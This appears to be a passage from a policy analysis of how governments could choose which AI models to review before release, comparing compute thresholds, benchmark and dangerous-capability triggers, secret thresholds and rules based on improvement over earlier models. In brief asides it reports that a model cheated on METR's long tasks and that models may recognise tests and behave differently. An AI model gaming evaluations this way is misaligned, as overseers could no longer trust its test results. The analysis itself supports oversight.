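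The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise, which weakens the rule for models behind the frontier. A budget model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 would exceed the threshold, but if the leading models are far ahead by then, its developer could submit its benchmark scores and ask for an exemption. The request might succeed even if the model were as useful to a hacker as a 2026 flagship. A near-copy of the current leader couldn't get an exemption this way, because it matches the most advanced models.

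The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that only one of the criteria for designation concerns compute. Others include benchmark results and the number of business users. Officials could therefore designate a popular model trained with little compute, if someone identified it and argued for its designation.

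Under the EU rule, the Commission considers that a model's life begins with its main training run and that everything the developer does to it afterwards is part of the same model. If a company releases five small upgrades of one large model, all five remain covered and the company must keep assessing their risks. A new, smaller model trained from scratch has its own count of training compute. It is less clear how the rule treats a small model distilled from a company's flagship, meaning one trained on the flagship's outputs. The Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

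A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could spend 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on retraining it, more than the threshold for an entirely new model, without taking on those duties. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute, so the rule would rarely apply to the change that matters most in an open-weight model.

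### American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the government when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order at least showed such reporting was workable, although nobody found out how accurate the reports would be if a developer had reason to mislead.

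California's frontier AI law, SB 53, kept the same threshold. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it imposes its strictest requirements only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the developer, so a model that exceeds the threshold still exceeds it after an upgrade. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one.

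Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and, like California's law, sets its training compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Neither state requires developers to wait for a government test before releasing a model.

The two states set a much higher compute threshold than Europe does. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the European threshold, but its training used less than half the compute needed to reach the states' threshold.

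### Why cheaper models fall below the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months (range 5 to 14). At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year (range 1.8 to 5.3).

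The table shows how the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would change at such rates. The rate of 6 is slightly above that range.

| Efficiency improvement per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |

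The last column is the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement. At 3 times a year, a developer could reproduce a flagship model that only just crossed California's threshold with a tenth of the compute about two years later. The new model would be just as dangerous, but the law would not cover it. Even at the slowest rate, a developer could reproduce the flagship with less compute than the threshold within months.

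These rates are only a guide. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for hacking or virology may fall faster or slower. Erben and colleagues add that experiments at the scale of frontier models cost too much to run, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. For example, DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, on less than a tenth of the compute. Part of that gap is due to Meta's choice of a dense design. V3 was also below the European threshold.

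Flagship models can also use less compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. According to Epoch, OpenAI had used a smaller model and concentrated on the later stages of training. If officials had reviewed only models that set compute records, they might have tested GPT-4.5 and skipped its more capable successor.

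Erben and colleagues had identified this kind of shift as a threat to compute thresholds. If developers mostly improve existing models through later training that needs little compute, total training compute barely changes while capability rises. The researchers saw no sign of this in their data. GPT-5 suggests that later training had already begun to matter more, although one release doesn't show that large training runs are no longer useful.

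Distillation creates a similar gap. Erben and colleagues recommend that a small model's compute total include the compute used to run the larger model it is distilled from, but not the compute used to train that model. This is sensible, since otherwise the same training run would be counted again for every model distilled from the larger one. But a small model can then gain much of a flagship model's capability while its official total stays low.

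Users can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer or try again. None of the thresholds Ansari surveyed counts the compute used to run a model. In the simulated network attacks described earlier, results kept improving as the models used more of this compute, so a model below the threshold may be able to do what a model above it does if someone pays for enough attempts.

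Compute thresholds therefore treat incremental models unevenly. An upgrade to a very large model usually stays covered, at least in Europe and California, because the compute used for the upgrade is added to the original total. A model that a company trains separately with less compute, or that a competitor builds that way a year later, is much more likely to fall below the threshold.

### Why the line also covers too many models

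Developers also keep spending more on training, and compute for the largest models is growing four- to fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of each year. The table gives their median forecasts.

| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
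|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 |

The forecast's 90 per cent range is 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. It is based on models from 2017 to 2023 in a database of notable models, so it probably undercounts smaller ones. It also includes some models that European law would not cover, such as those offered only in China. A separate forecast by Erben and colleagues, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above the European threshold, which is too wide for an agency to plan its staffing.

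Many of these models will be harmless. Erben and colleagues argue that the European threshold already covers models from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and they recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP. They would use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability.

Their argument is convincing for models that date from 2023, but less so for new models trained with the same amount of compute. In 2023 the largest model in Kumar and Manning's data, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 would achieve as much as a 2023 run of about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 50 times Gemini Ultra's compute. A model just above the threshold in 2028 may be small compared with the leading models and still be far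 more capable than any model that existed when the EU chose the threshold.

### Compute as a first screen

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept that these thresholds are crude. In an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that regulators should use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, first through notification and then through evaluation, but that compute alone shouldn't determine what a developer has to do about the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advises against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. In their work for California, Bommasani and colleagues called compute the best of the cost-based measures but also warned against using it alone.

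This defence works well for harmless models above the threshold. If the first step is only a notice and a short review of the results, a developer loses little when its model is safe. A compute threshold can also give testers advance warning. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers give notice three to four weeks before training begins. Frontier training runs usually take two to four months, so an agency could have several months to prepare.

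A compute threshold used as a screen helps much less with dangerous models that fall below it, because those models never reach closer review. The EU's power to designate such models is meant for these cases, but somebody has to notice the model first, and one that was trained with little compute and sets no performance records is easy to overlook. Regulators could use other measures alongside compute to catch these models, but they would need information that compute thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

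### Would a lower line catch them?

The simplest fix is to lower the compute threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes 10²⁴ FLOP as the most cautious of three possible thresholds but warns that it may burden developers unnecessarily.

Lowering the American threshold from 10²⁶ FLOP to the European level of 10²⁵ looks manageable. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about 23 models cross 10²⁶ during 2027 and about 40 cross 10²⁵, so the change would add roughly 17 models that year. The difference is similar in 2026 and 2028. An agency could probably read a notice about each additional model and test it on a few hard tasks, even if it couldn't fully review them all. Erben and colleagues worry that a lower threshold would also cover many old models, but this matters less for testing before release, since those models have already been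 released.

Lowering the threshold further, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP, would add more models to test. By the end of 2023, 19 notable models had crossed 10²⁴ FLOP and only 4 had crossed 10²⁵, and the database is less complete for smaller models. Yet if efficiency improves threefold each year, a threshold set at 10²⁵ to catch a particular danger would need to fall to 10²⁴ about two years later. Lowering the threshold once would keep it useful for longer with a reasonable amount of extra testing, but lowering it whenever efficiency improves would eventually cover many ordinary products.

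### Would an indexed line?

An indexed threshold rises with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. It would apply to a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 35, a much steadier workload than under a fixed threshold. Erben and colleagues note that developers would find it harder to plan, and that a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose its largest run.

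For incremental models, the bigger problem is that the threshold rises while the compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose the largest run uses 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold is a tenth of that, and a dangerous capability takes exactly the threshold amount, 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, the threshold reaches 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP after two years. If efficiency also improves threefold each year, the capability by then takes only 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 1/144 of the new threshold.

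A wider band helps only briefly. Covering models within a factor of about 30 of the largest run, instead of 10, would raise the median to between 20 and 24 a year. But in this example the line and the dangerous model move apart twelvefold each year, so the extra width would keep the model covered for less than six months. An indexed line is a reasonable way to choose frontier models for a small team of testers. As a way of finding cheaper models with last year's dangerous skills, it is worse than leaving the number alone. (A trigger based on how much a developer's compute has grown since its last test would have a similar blind spot.)

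Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that regulators could adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They want to restrict very large training runs, which goes further than testing before release. Their proposal would move the threshold in the right direction for incremental models. But officials would have to measure performance to know when to move it, and they would be reacting to an efficient model that had already been built. They would also need the developer to disclose how much compute it had used, which a company just below the threshold has little reason to do.

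## Thresholds based on benchmark scores and dangerous-capability tests

Measuring performance directly avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. If a developer reproduces a flagship model with a tenth of the compute, the new model may fall below a compute threshold, but its test scores will be about the same. However, it is hard to choose a test that measures danger and to run it well enough to trust the result.

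### What to measure

A general benchmark is a fixed set of tasks in a field such as programming or mathematics. The score is usually the percentage a model gets right. LiveCodeBench, for example, consists of problems from programming contests, and a government could review every model that scores above 50 per cent on it. Developers run such benchmarks anyway and often publish the results, so the rule would require little extra testing. But it would use programming skill as a proxy for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and some models may be much better at one than the other.

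A composite index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with a statistical model that estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Officials could review any new model that scores at least as high as a chosen older flagship, though they would have to allow for changes in the index over time. A flaw in one benchmark distorts an index less than it distorts a threshold based on that benchmark alone. However, an index can easily hide a single dangerous skill, as an average would with the hypothetical virology model described earlier.

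Dangerous-capability tests, such as AISI's simulated company network for hacking, come closer to the harm itself than general benchmarks do. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting from a threat and working out how much skill a model would need to make it serious. One example is a model that runs inside a company's network, writes malicious code and moves between machines, with a high probability of evading standard security software. Officials would review any model that could do this in a realistic test. These tests take more work than general benchmarks, and officials need a separate one for each danger.

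Perplexity is a more basic measure, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes using it alongside other evaluations to set capability thresholds for all developers, who would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a probability of 1/5 has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better.

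OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code. Missing the gains from reasoning matters a lot for incremental models, because a company could train last year's model to reason better and make it much more useful to a hacker while its perplexity hardly changed.

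### Margins below the danger level

A test shows only what a model did under the test's conditions, and the same model might do more with better tools or more computing time. Officials who wait until a model reaches the danger level in their own tests may therefore act too late, so they need to set the threshold for acting below that level.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two common ways to set the margin, either as an amount of effective compute (training compute adjusted for gains in efficiency) or as a number of months. Developers then estimate what a model would score if it were that far short of the danger level, and use that score as the trigger.

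OpenAI's results suggest how large the margin may need to be. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). That is a rise of about 16 points a month. If 76 per cent were the danger level and officials wanted two months' warning, they would have to start reviewing models at about 43 per cent. (Two results are a thin basis for a trend, and the next rise could come all at once.)

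That margin allows for future progress, but officials need another to allow for weak elicitation. Suppose they consider a model dangerous if it averages at least 18 of the 32 steps on AISI's network, and a new model averages 12 with 10 million tokens per attempt. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on this network by up to 59 per cent. With a gain of that size, the new model would average about 19 steps. The same model would therefore avoid review if tested with 10 million tokens per attempt but require it if tested with 100 million.

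To catch a model that reaches 18 steps only with a larger budget, officials would have to set the trigger on the smaller-budget test at about 11 steps, which is 18 divided by 1.59. They would then also review some models that gain little from a larger budget and never reach 18.

Anterola and colleagues would instead fix the budget at 100 million tokens, along with the number of attempts and the software that runs the model. A model meets their lowest cyber trigger if the lower end of the confidence interval for its rate of complete attacks is above zero. A single success is enough to meet this trigger, although they chose the rule so that one lucky attempt wouldn't decide the result. With the Clopper–Pearson interval they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25 per cent.

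So the rule would cover any model that completes the attack once. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that succeeded in one of ten attempts, would qualify if it did the same under the rule's test conditions. The rule is therefore good at catching models behind the frontier, but whether it catches a particular model depends heavily on luck. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts has a 40 per cent chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 79 per cent chance in thirty.

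### Levels that developers already use

Some developers have written thresholds into their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from Magic, a company that builds AI for programming. If a Magic model scored above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, the company would run full dangerous-capability tests before developing it further or releasing it.

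That score was once hard to reach. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 48.8 per cent on problems from April to June 2024. A model that barely passes Magic's trigger today would be more than two years behind the leaders.

OpenAI and Anthropic base their thresholds on descriptions of dangerous abilities instead of scores. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has High and Critical levels for hacking. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The table also includes Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues.

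| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Would it cover a model behind the frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| Magic's trigger | Score above 50% on LiveCodeBench | Yes, including many that are probably harmless |
| OpenAI High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically | Yes, if it can do this without much human help |
| OpenAI Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Only if it comes close to GPT-6 Astra |
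| Google DeepMind's cyber threshold | Help with major attacks enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI | Yes |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Help make known kinds of weapon | Yes, as with Claude Opus 5 |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Help make new kinds of weapon | Unlikely, since Mythos 5 fell short of it |

None of these definitions depends on how a model compares with the best one on the market. But OpenAI considers other companies' behaviour when it assesses marginal risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let standards weaken across the industry. All twelve companies in their study scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept.

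A fixed level worked as intended for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on sale, but still treated it as having CB-1 capabilities, though not CB-2. In September, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same biology safeguards as Fable, which suggests it treats that model as at least CB-1 too.

CB-2 is harder to judge. In its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 hadn't reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's decision on that later model depended heavily on evaluations run by people. These evaluations are slow and expensive, so a developer has a reason to skip them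 for a minor upgrade and rely on its judgment of an earlier model.

Anthropic had no threshold for hacking as of July, according to Anterola and colleagues. It had put off defining one in an earlier policy and dropped the category in February 2026. This matters for incremental models because Anthropic reported on 1 September that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every cyber evaluation. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 equalled or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on all of them. Unless Anthropic has added a cyber threshold since July, Opus 5.5 crossed no formal threshold despite its improvement over Opus 5.

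OpenAI's High level has a different gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the level vague and objects that it requires automation. A cheap model that made a human hacker ten times faster might never reach High.

However, OpenAI doesn't always wait for proof that a model has reached a capability level. In December 2025 it was preparing for each new model as though it could reach High, presumably including minor upgrades. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. A government could copy this approach by reviewing a model unless its developer can show that it falls below the relevant level.

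Governments should be careful about adopting the levels themselves, because companies can change them. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A model's danger also depends on more than its ability. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success causes. As in the earlier example of the attacker with $1,000, a cheaper model with a lower success rate can cause more expected harm if the attacker can afford enough extra attempts. Officials who set a threshold on success rate alone could miss such a model.

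### How scores go wrong

The software around a model can change its score more than a new version of the model would. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two results on the same day for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up that the foundation uses to compare companies, and 99.9 per cent with a set-up that included OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. A review threshold of 80 per cent would cover Astra only with the second set-up.

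The standard set-up is fairer for ranking models, but the higher score is a better guide to which models need a safety review, because attackers can build tools too. If officials let every developer use its own set-up, though, a dangerous model from a small company with poor tools may score below the threshold, so officials should probably test models with both set-ups.

Hacking tests have the same problem. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models solved about 20 per cent of CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent on part of the set when run with OpenAI's internal software. The models and tasks differ, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the software. Someone who saw only the first figure could judge the danger very differently from someone who saw only the second.

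Benchmarks also contain mistakes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software problems. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only 84 per cent and stay below a threshold of 85. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

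In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected its FrontierMath benchmark to address errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. After so many corrections, the old scores aren't comparable with the new ones. Officials who had set a threshold on the old version would have to choose a new one or retest older models to find the equivalent score on the new version.

How evaluators score cheating is another source of error. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. If officials reviewed any model that could do a 40-hour task, Sol would qualify under two of the three estimates. Officials might reasonably want to review a model that cheats this often whatever its score. Models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently in real use.

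Testing is still useful, because a model that scores far above or below a threshold will usually stay on the same side after reasonable changes to the test. Errors matter most when a model scores near the threshold, and a company that releases a long series of small upgrades will at some point have such a model.

### Who runs the first test?

If test results decide which models get a full review, someone has to test each model first. This first test can be much shorter than the full review, but a short test is more likely to underestimate a model's capabilities. Officials therefore need to set the threshold well below the level of capability that concerns them.

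Under METR's template, a developer first runs low-cost benchmarks of general ability and of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. If a model reaches the limit on any of them, or was specially trained on chemical or biological data, the developer must run more thorough tests. METR leaves the limits blank but lists scores to guide the choice. On ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79 per cent, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1 per cent and the older GPT-4o 57.4 per cent. A cautious developer might set its limit at 50 per cent.

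Developers could run the first test and report the results to the government. They already have the model, and careful developers test even minor releases. Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 even though it was weaker than the company's leading models, and found it less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. Less careful companies may skip such tests, and any company that wants a quick launch has a reason not to look too hard for dangerous skills. It could make a model seem less capable by testing it with few attempts and poor tools, even if it reported the results accurately.

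Government testers could run a quick screen themselves, with a few hard tasks in each dangerous field. They would have no commercial reason to get a low score, and they could keep the tasks secret so that nobody could train a model on them. But they would need access to every model that might qualify, including models from companies with no testing agreement. They would also know less than the developer about how to get a model to perform at its best, and would have little time to learn.

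A public proxy, such as a general benchmark with a published limit, is easiest for small developers, who can run it without contacting anyone. Its results are also easy to check. If a company reports 45 per cent before launch and outsiders get 60 per cent afterwards with the same set-up, officials know that something was wrong. By then it is too late to test that model before release, and if its weights are open it may be too late to do anything about it, but the check would make companies more careful about the next one. The main drawback is that developers can train on a public benchmark or avoid training on it, so officials would have to replace it regularly.

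Each case involves a similar trade-off between missing dangerous models and reviewing safe ones. Suppose 8 of 40 new models are dangerous. A screen that catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags a quarter of the others would send about 15 models to full review and miss about one dangerous model. With a lower trigger, the screen might catch 98 per cent and wrongly flag half, sending about 24 models to review with a much smaller chance of missing a dangerous one. These percentages are invented, and to estimate the real ones, officials would have to give full reviews to some models the screen did not flag.

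### Should the threshold be secret?

Under Executive Order 14409, the American government has chosen a classified cyber benchmark with a classified threshold. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the framework said its unclassified part requires that a covered model be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

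If that account is right, whether an incremental model qualifies could depend mainly on the term "state-of-the-art". A near-copy of the leading model might qualify, but a cheaper model that could hack as well as last year's flagship probably wouldn't, even if it scored above the NSA's threshold. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out.

De Mooy wants a public screen alongside classified tests partly so that a developer can predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. Her proposal would make public the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides. She also wants officials to look for later training that changes what a model can do, and to consider how its developer releases it.

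One reason for secrecy is that people can learn about hacking from a good test of hacking ability. Its tasks may use flaws that nobody has fixed, and a foreign government could learn from a detailed threshold which attacks the NSA now considers practical. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a related tension in reviewing systems that can help defenders but also make attacks easier. If the threshold score were public, developers could also keep their models just below it.

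These are good reasons to keep the test tasks and detailed results secret, and De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but they are weaker reasons for hiding the categories. OpenAI has already published a description of the hacking skills that count as Critical, so a similar description from the government would give attackers little new information. The worry about gaming is more serious, but secrecy doesn't remove it. According to Axios, the government can share the classified threshold with developers "as appropriate", so the large companies that work most closely with officials may learn it while smaller ones do not.

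Officials could avoid revealing the real threshold by setting the public screen well below it. A developer whose model reached the screen would learn only that it should contact the government, and the classified test would determine whether the model qualified. The wide margin would also help catch qualifying models that do badly in a quick test. The screen should measure capability as well as compute so that it covers incremental models.

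The White House has shown little interest in publishing even the unclassified parts. An official told Axios that the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast them to everyone" just because they were unclassified. Stan reports that the coalition that asked for publication in September, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that secrecy favours the biggest companies.

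Another option is to let more people with security clearances check the secret test. The Federation of American Scientists suggests having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models against the standard, while government agencies still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Their assessments could catch mistakes in the NSA's test or its results. But a small developer with a capable, cheap model still couldn't know that it should submit it for testing.

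## Thresholds based on improvement over earlier models

Under a relative threshold, a model qualifies for review if it improves enough on an earlier model, regardless of its absolute score. AISI's director seemed to mean something like this when he wrote of "industry-wide capability jumps", but he gave no figures. A working rule needs a measure of capability, a minimum improvement that counts as a jump, and a baseline for comparison.

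Officials could measure improvement over the best model anyone has released, which is the usual meaning of a capability jump. They could measure it over the developer's own previous best, so that a company far behind the leaders comes under review when it makes a big advance. They could also use the last model the government reviewed, because officials have seen what that model can do. Or they could use one fixed model, for example by reviewing every model that scores at least 5 points higher than GPT-5. The qualifying score would then never change, so this amounts to an absolute threshold.

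### Three years of record-setting models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the composite score described in the previous section, makes it possible to try these rules on real releases. In a table that Epoch AI published in mid-2026, 23 models set a new record when they came out, from GPT-4 at 125.8 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 in April 2026. (That total includes models overtaken on the day of their release. Epoch itself counts only 17 leaders after GPT-4.)

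Suppose a 5-point gain triggers a review, though no government is known to use this threshold. Only two models in three years would have qualified if governments measured the gain from the previous record, but five would have qualified if they measured it from the last reviewed model, starting with GPT-4.

| Model | Released | ECI | Rise over the previous record | Rise over the last reviewed model |
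|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.85 | 5.85 | 10.03 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.74 | 6.18 | 6.89 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.04 | 0.94 | 5.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.43 | 2.95 | 5.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.63 | 0.72 | 5.20 |

From o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the highest score rose by 18.6 points in 16 months, but no single release raised it by 5 points or more. A government that reviewed only models that beat the previous record by at least 5 points would have reviewed none in that time.

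Progress has sped up. According to Epoch AI's later data, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the models before that kind of reasoning training. But GPT-4 kept the top score for 352 days, while the median leader since then has kept it for about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises about 1.9 points in seven weeks. If the same progress had come in one release every six months, each step would have been 7 points and every release would have triggered a review. Whether the previous-record rule triggers a review therefore depends heavily on how often companies release models, which has little to do with how dangerous the models are.

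With a smaller step of 3 points, the previous-record rule still catches only o1-preview and o1, because Gemini 3 Pro falls just short. With a step of 2 points, it catches five models. The last-reviewed rule catches eight models with a step of 3 points and ten with a step of 2.

The last-reviewed rule also works better when a government misses a model, as AISI missed Mythos 5.1. GPT-5.2 came out about three weeks after Gemini 3 Pro and beat it by only 0.3 points. If officials had had no access to Gemini 3 Pro, they would have reviewed neither model under the previous-record rule. Under the last-reviewed rule, GPT-5.2 would have qualified because it scored 5.7 points higher than o3-pro, the last model they had reviewed.

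But when all companies share one reference point, reviewing one company's model can exempt another company's model from review. None of the five models in the table comes from Anthropic, although Claude models set the record several times in those three years. Officials following this rule would have learned a lot about the frontier but nothing about Anthropic's safeguards.

### How stable are the scores?

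Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together whenever it adds models or benchmarks, so a model's score can change even when Epoch AI has no new results for it. In the edition based on data from 1 September 2026, o3-pro scores 147.5 instead of 148.0. This puts it 4.8 points above o1, so it no longer triggers a review, and every later reference point changes too. The last-reviewed rule still selects five models, all from OpenAI, but the last three are now GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

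The previous-record rule selects the same two models in both editions. It is more stable here mainly because no later model comes close to beating the previous record by 5 points.

The uncertainty about a score can be larger than the step. In the later edition, the 90 per cent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9. Officials would be even less certain before a release, because Epoch combines results from more than 50 benchmarks and an unreleased model may have results on only a few. A developer could also report only its best results. Epoch reduces that problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, and a government would need to do something similar.

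Officials could avoid some of this trouble by keeping the last reviewed model available and testing it alongside the new one, on the same tasks with the same tools. Recalculating the index then wouldn't matter, because they would be comparing two fresh results. They would still have to allow for chance differences in the results and for the possibility that the new model works better with different tools.

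### Models behind the record

A model that scores below the record doesn't trigger a review under either version of the rule. It shows no improvement when officials measure from the previous record. The second version measures from the last reviewed model, so if officials review every model that qualifies, any model that scores at least 5 points above the reference point becomes the new reference point. The record is therefore always less than 5 points above the last reviewed model, and so is any model that scores below the record.

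The later edition lists 58 models released between January and mid-August 2026. The table shows how many would qualify under each reference point, again with a step of 5. It assumes that officials had already reviewed GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, as the last-reviewed rule would have required.

| Reference point | Models that qualify | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model from any developer | 0 | No | No |
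| Last reviewed model | 1 | No | No |
| Developer's own previous best | 7 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5, permanently | 19 | Yes | Yes |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models that the American government held back in June, doesn't qualify under the top three rows either. It scores 161.1, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, so a jump on this index was not what worried officials.

A rule based on improvement over the developer's own previous best gives very different results from the other relative rules. None of the seven models it selects held the industry record. One is Kimi K3, which scored about 5 points below the record but 6.3 points above Moonshot's previous best. Another is Meta's Muse Spark, which beat the company's previous best by 19.5 points. A company's testers and safeguards may not keep up with an advance of that size, so officials have good reason to review the model.

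This rule still misses the near-copies that started the debate. Terra and Luna were weaker than OpenAI's existing best, and so were many of the other cheap models that leading companies sold. A company with no earlier model also has no reference point. Thinking Machines, for example, had no earlier model in the index when it released Inkling in July 2026. Officials could review every new developer's first serious model.

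Very small differences can also decide which models qualify. Claude Opus 4.6 qualifies with a rise of 5.01 points over Opus 4.5, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, does not, with a rise of 4.75 points over Opus 4.8.

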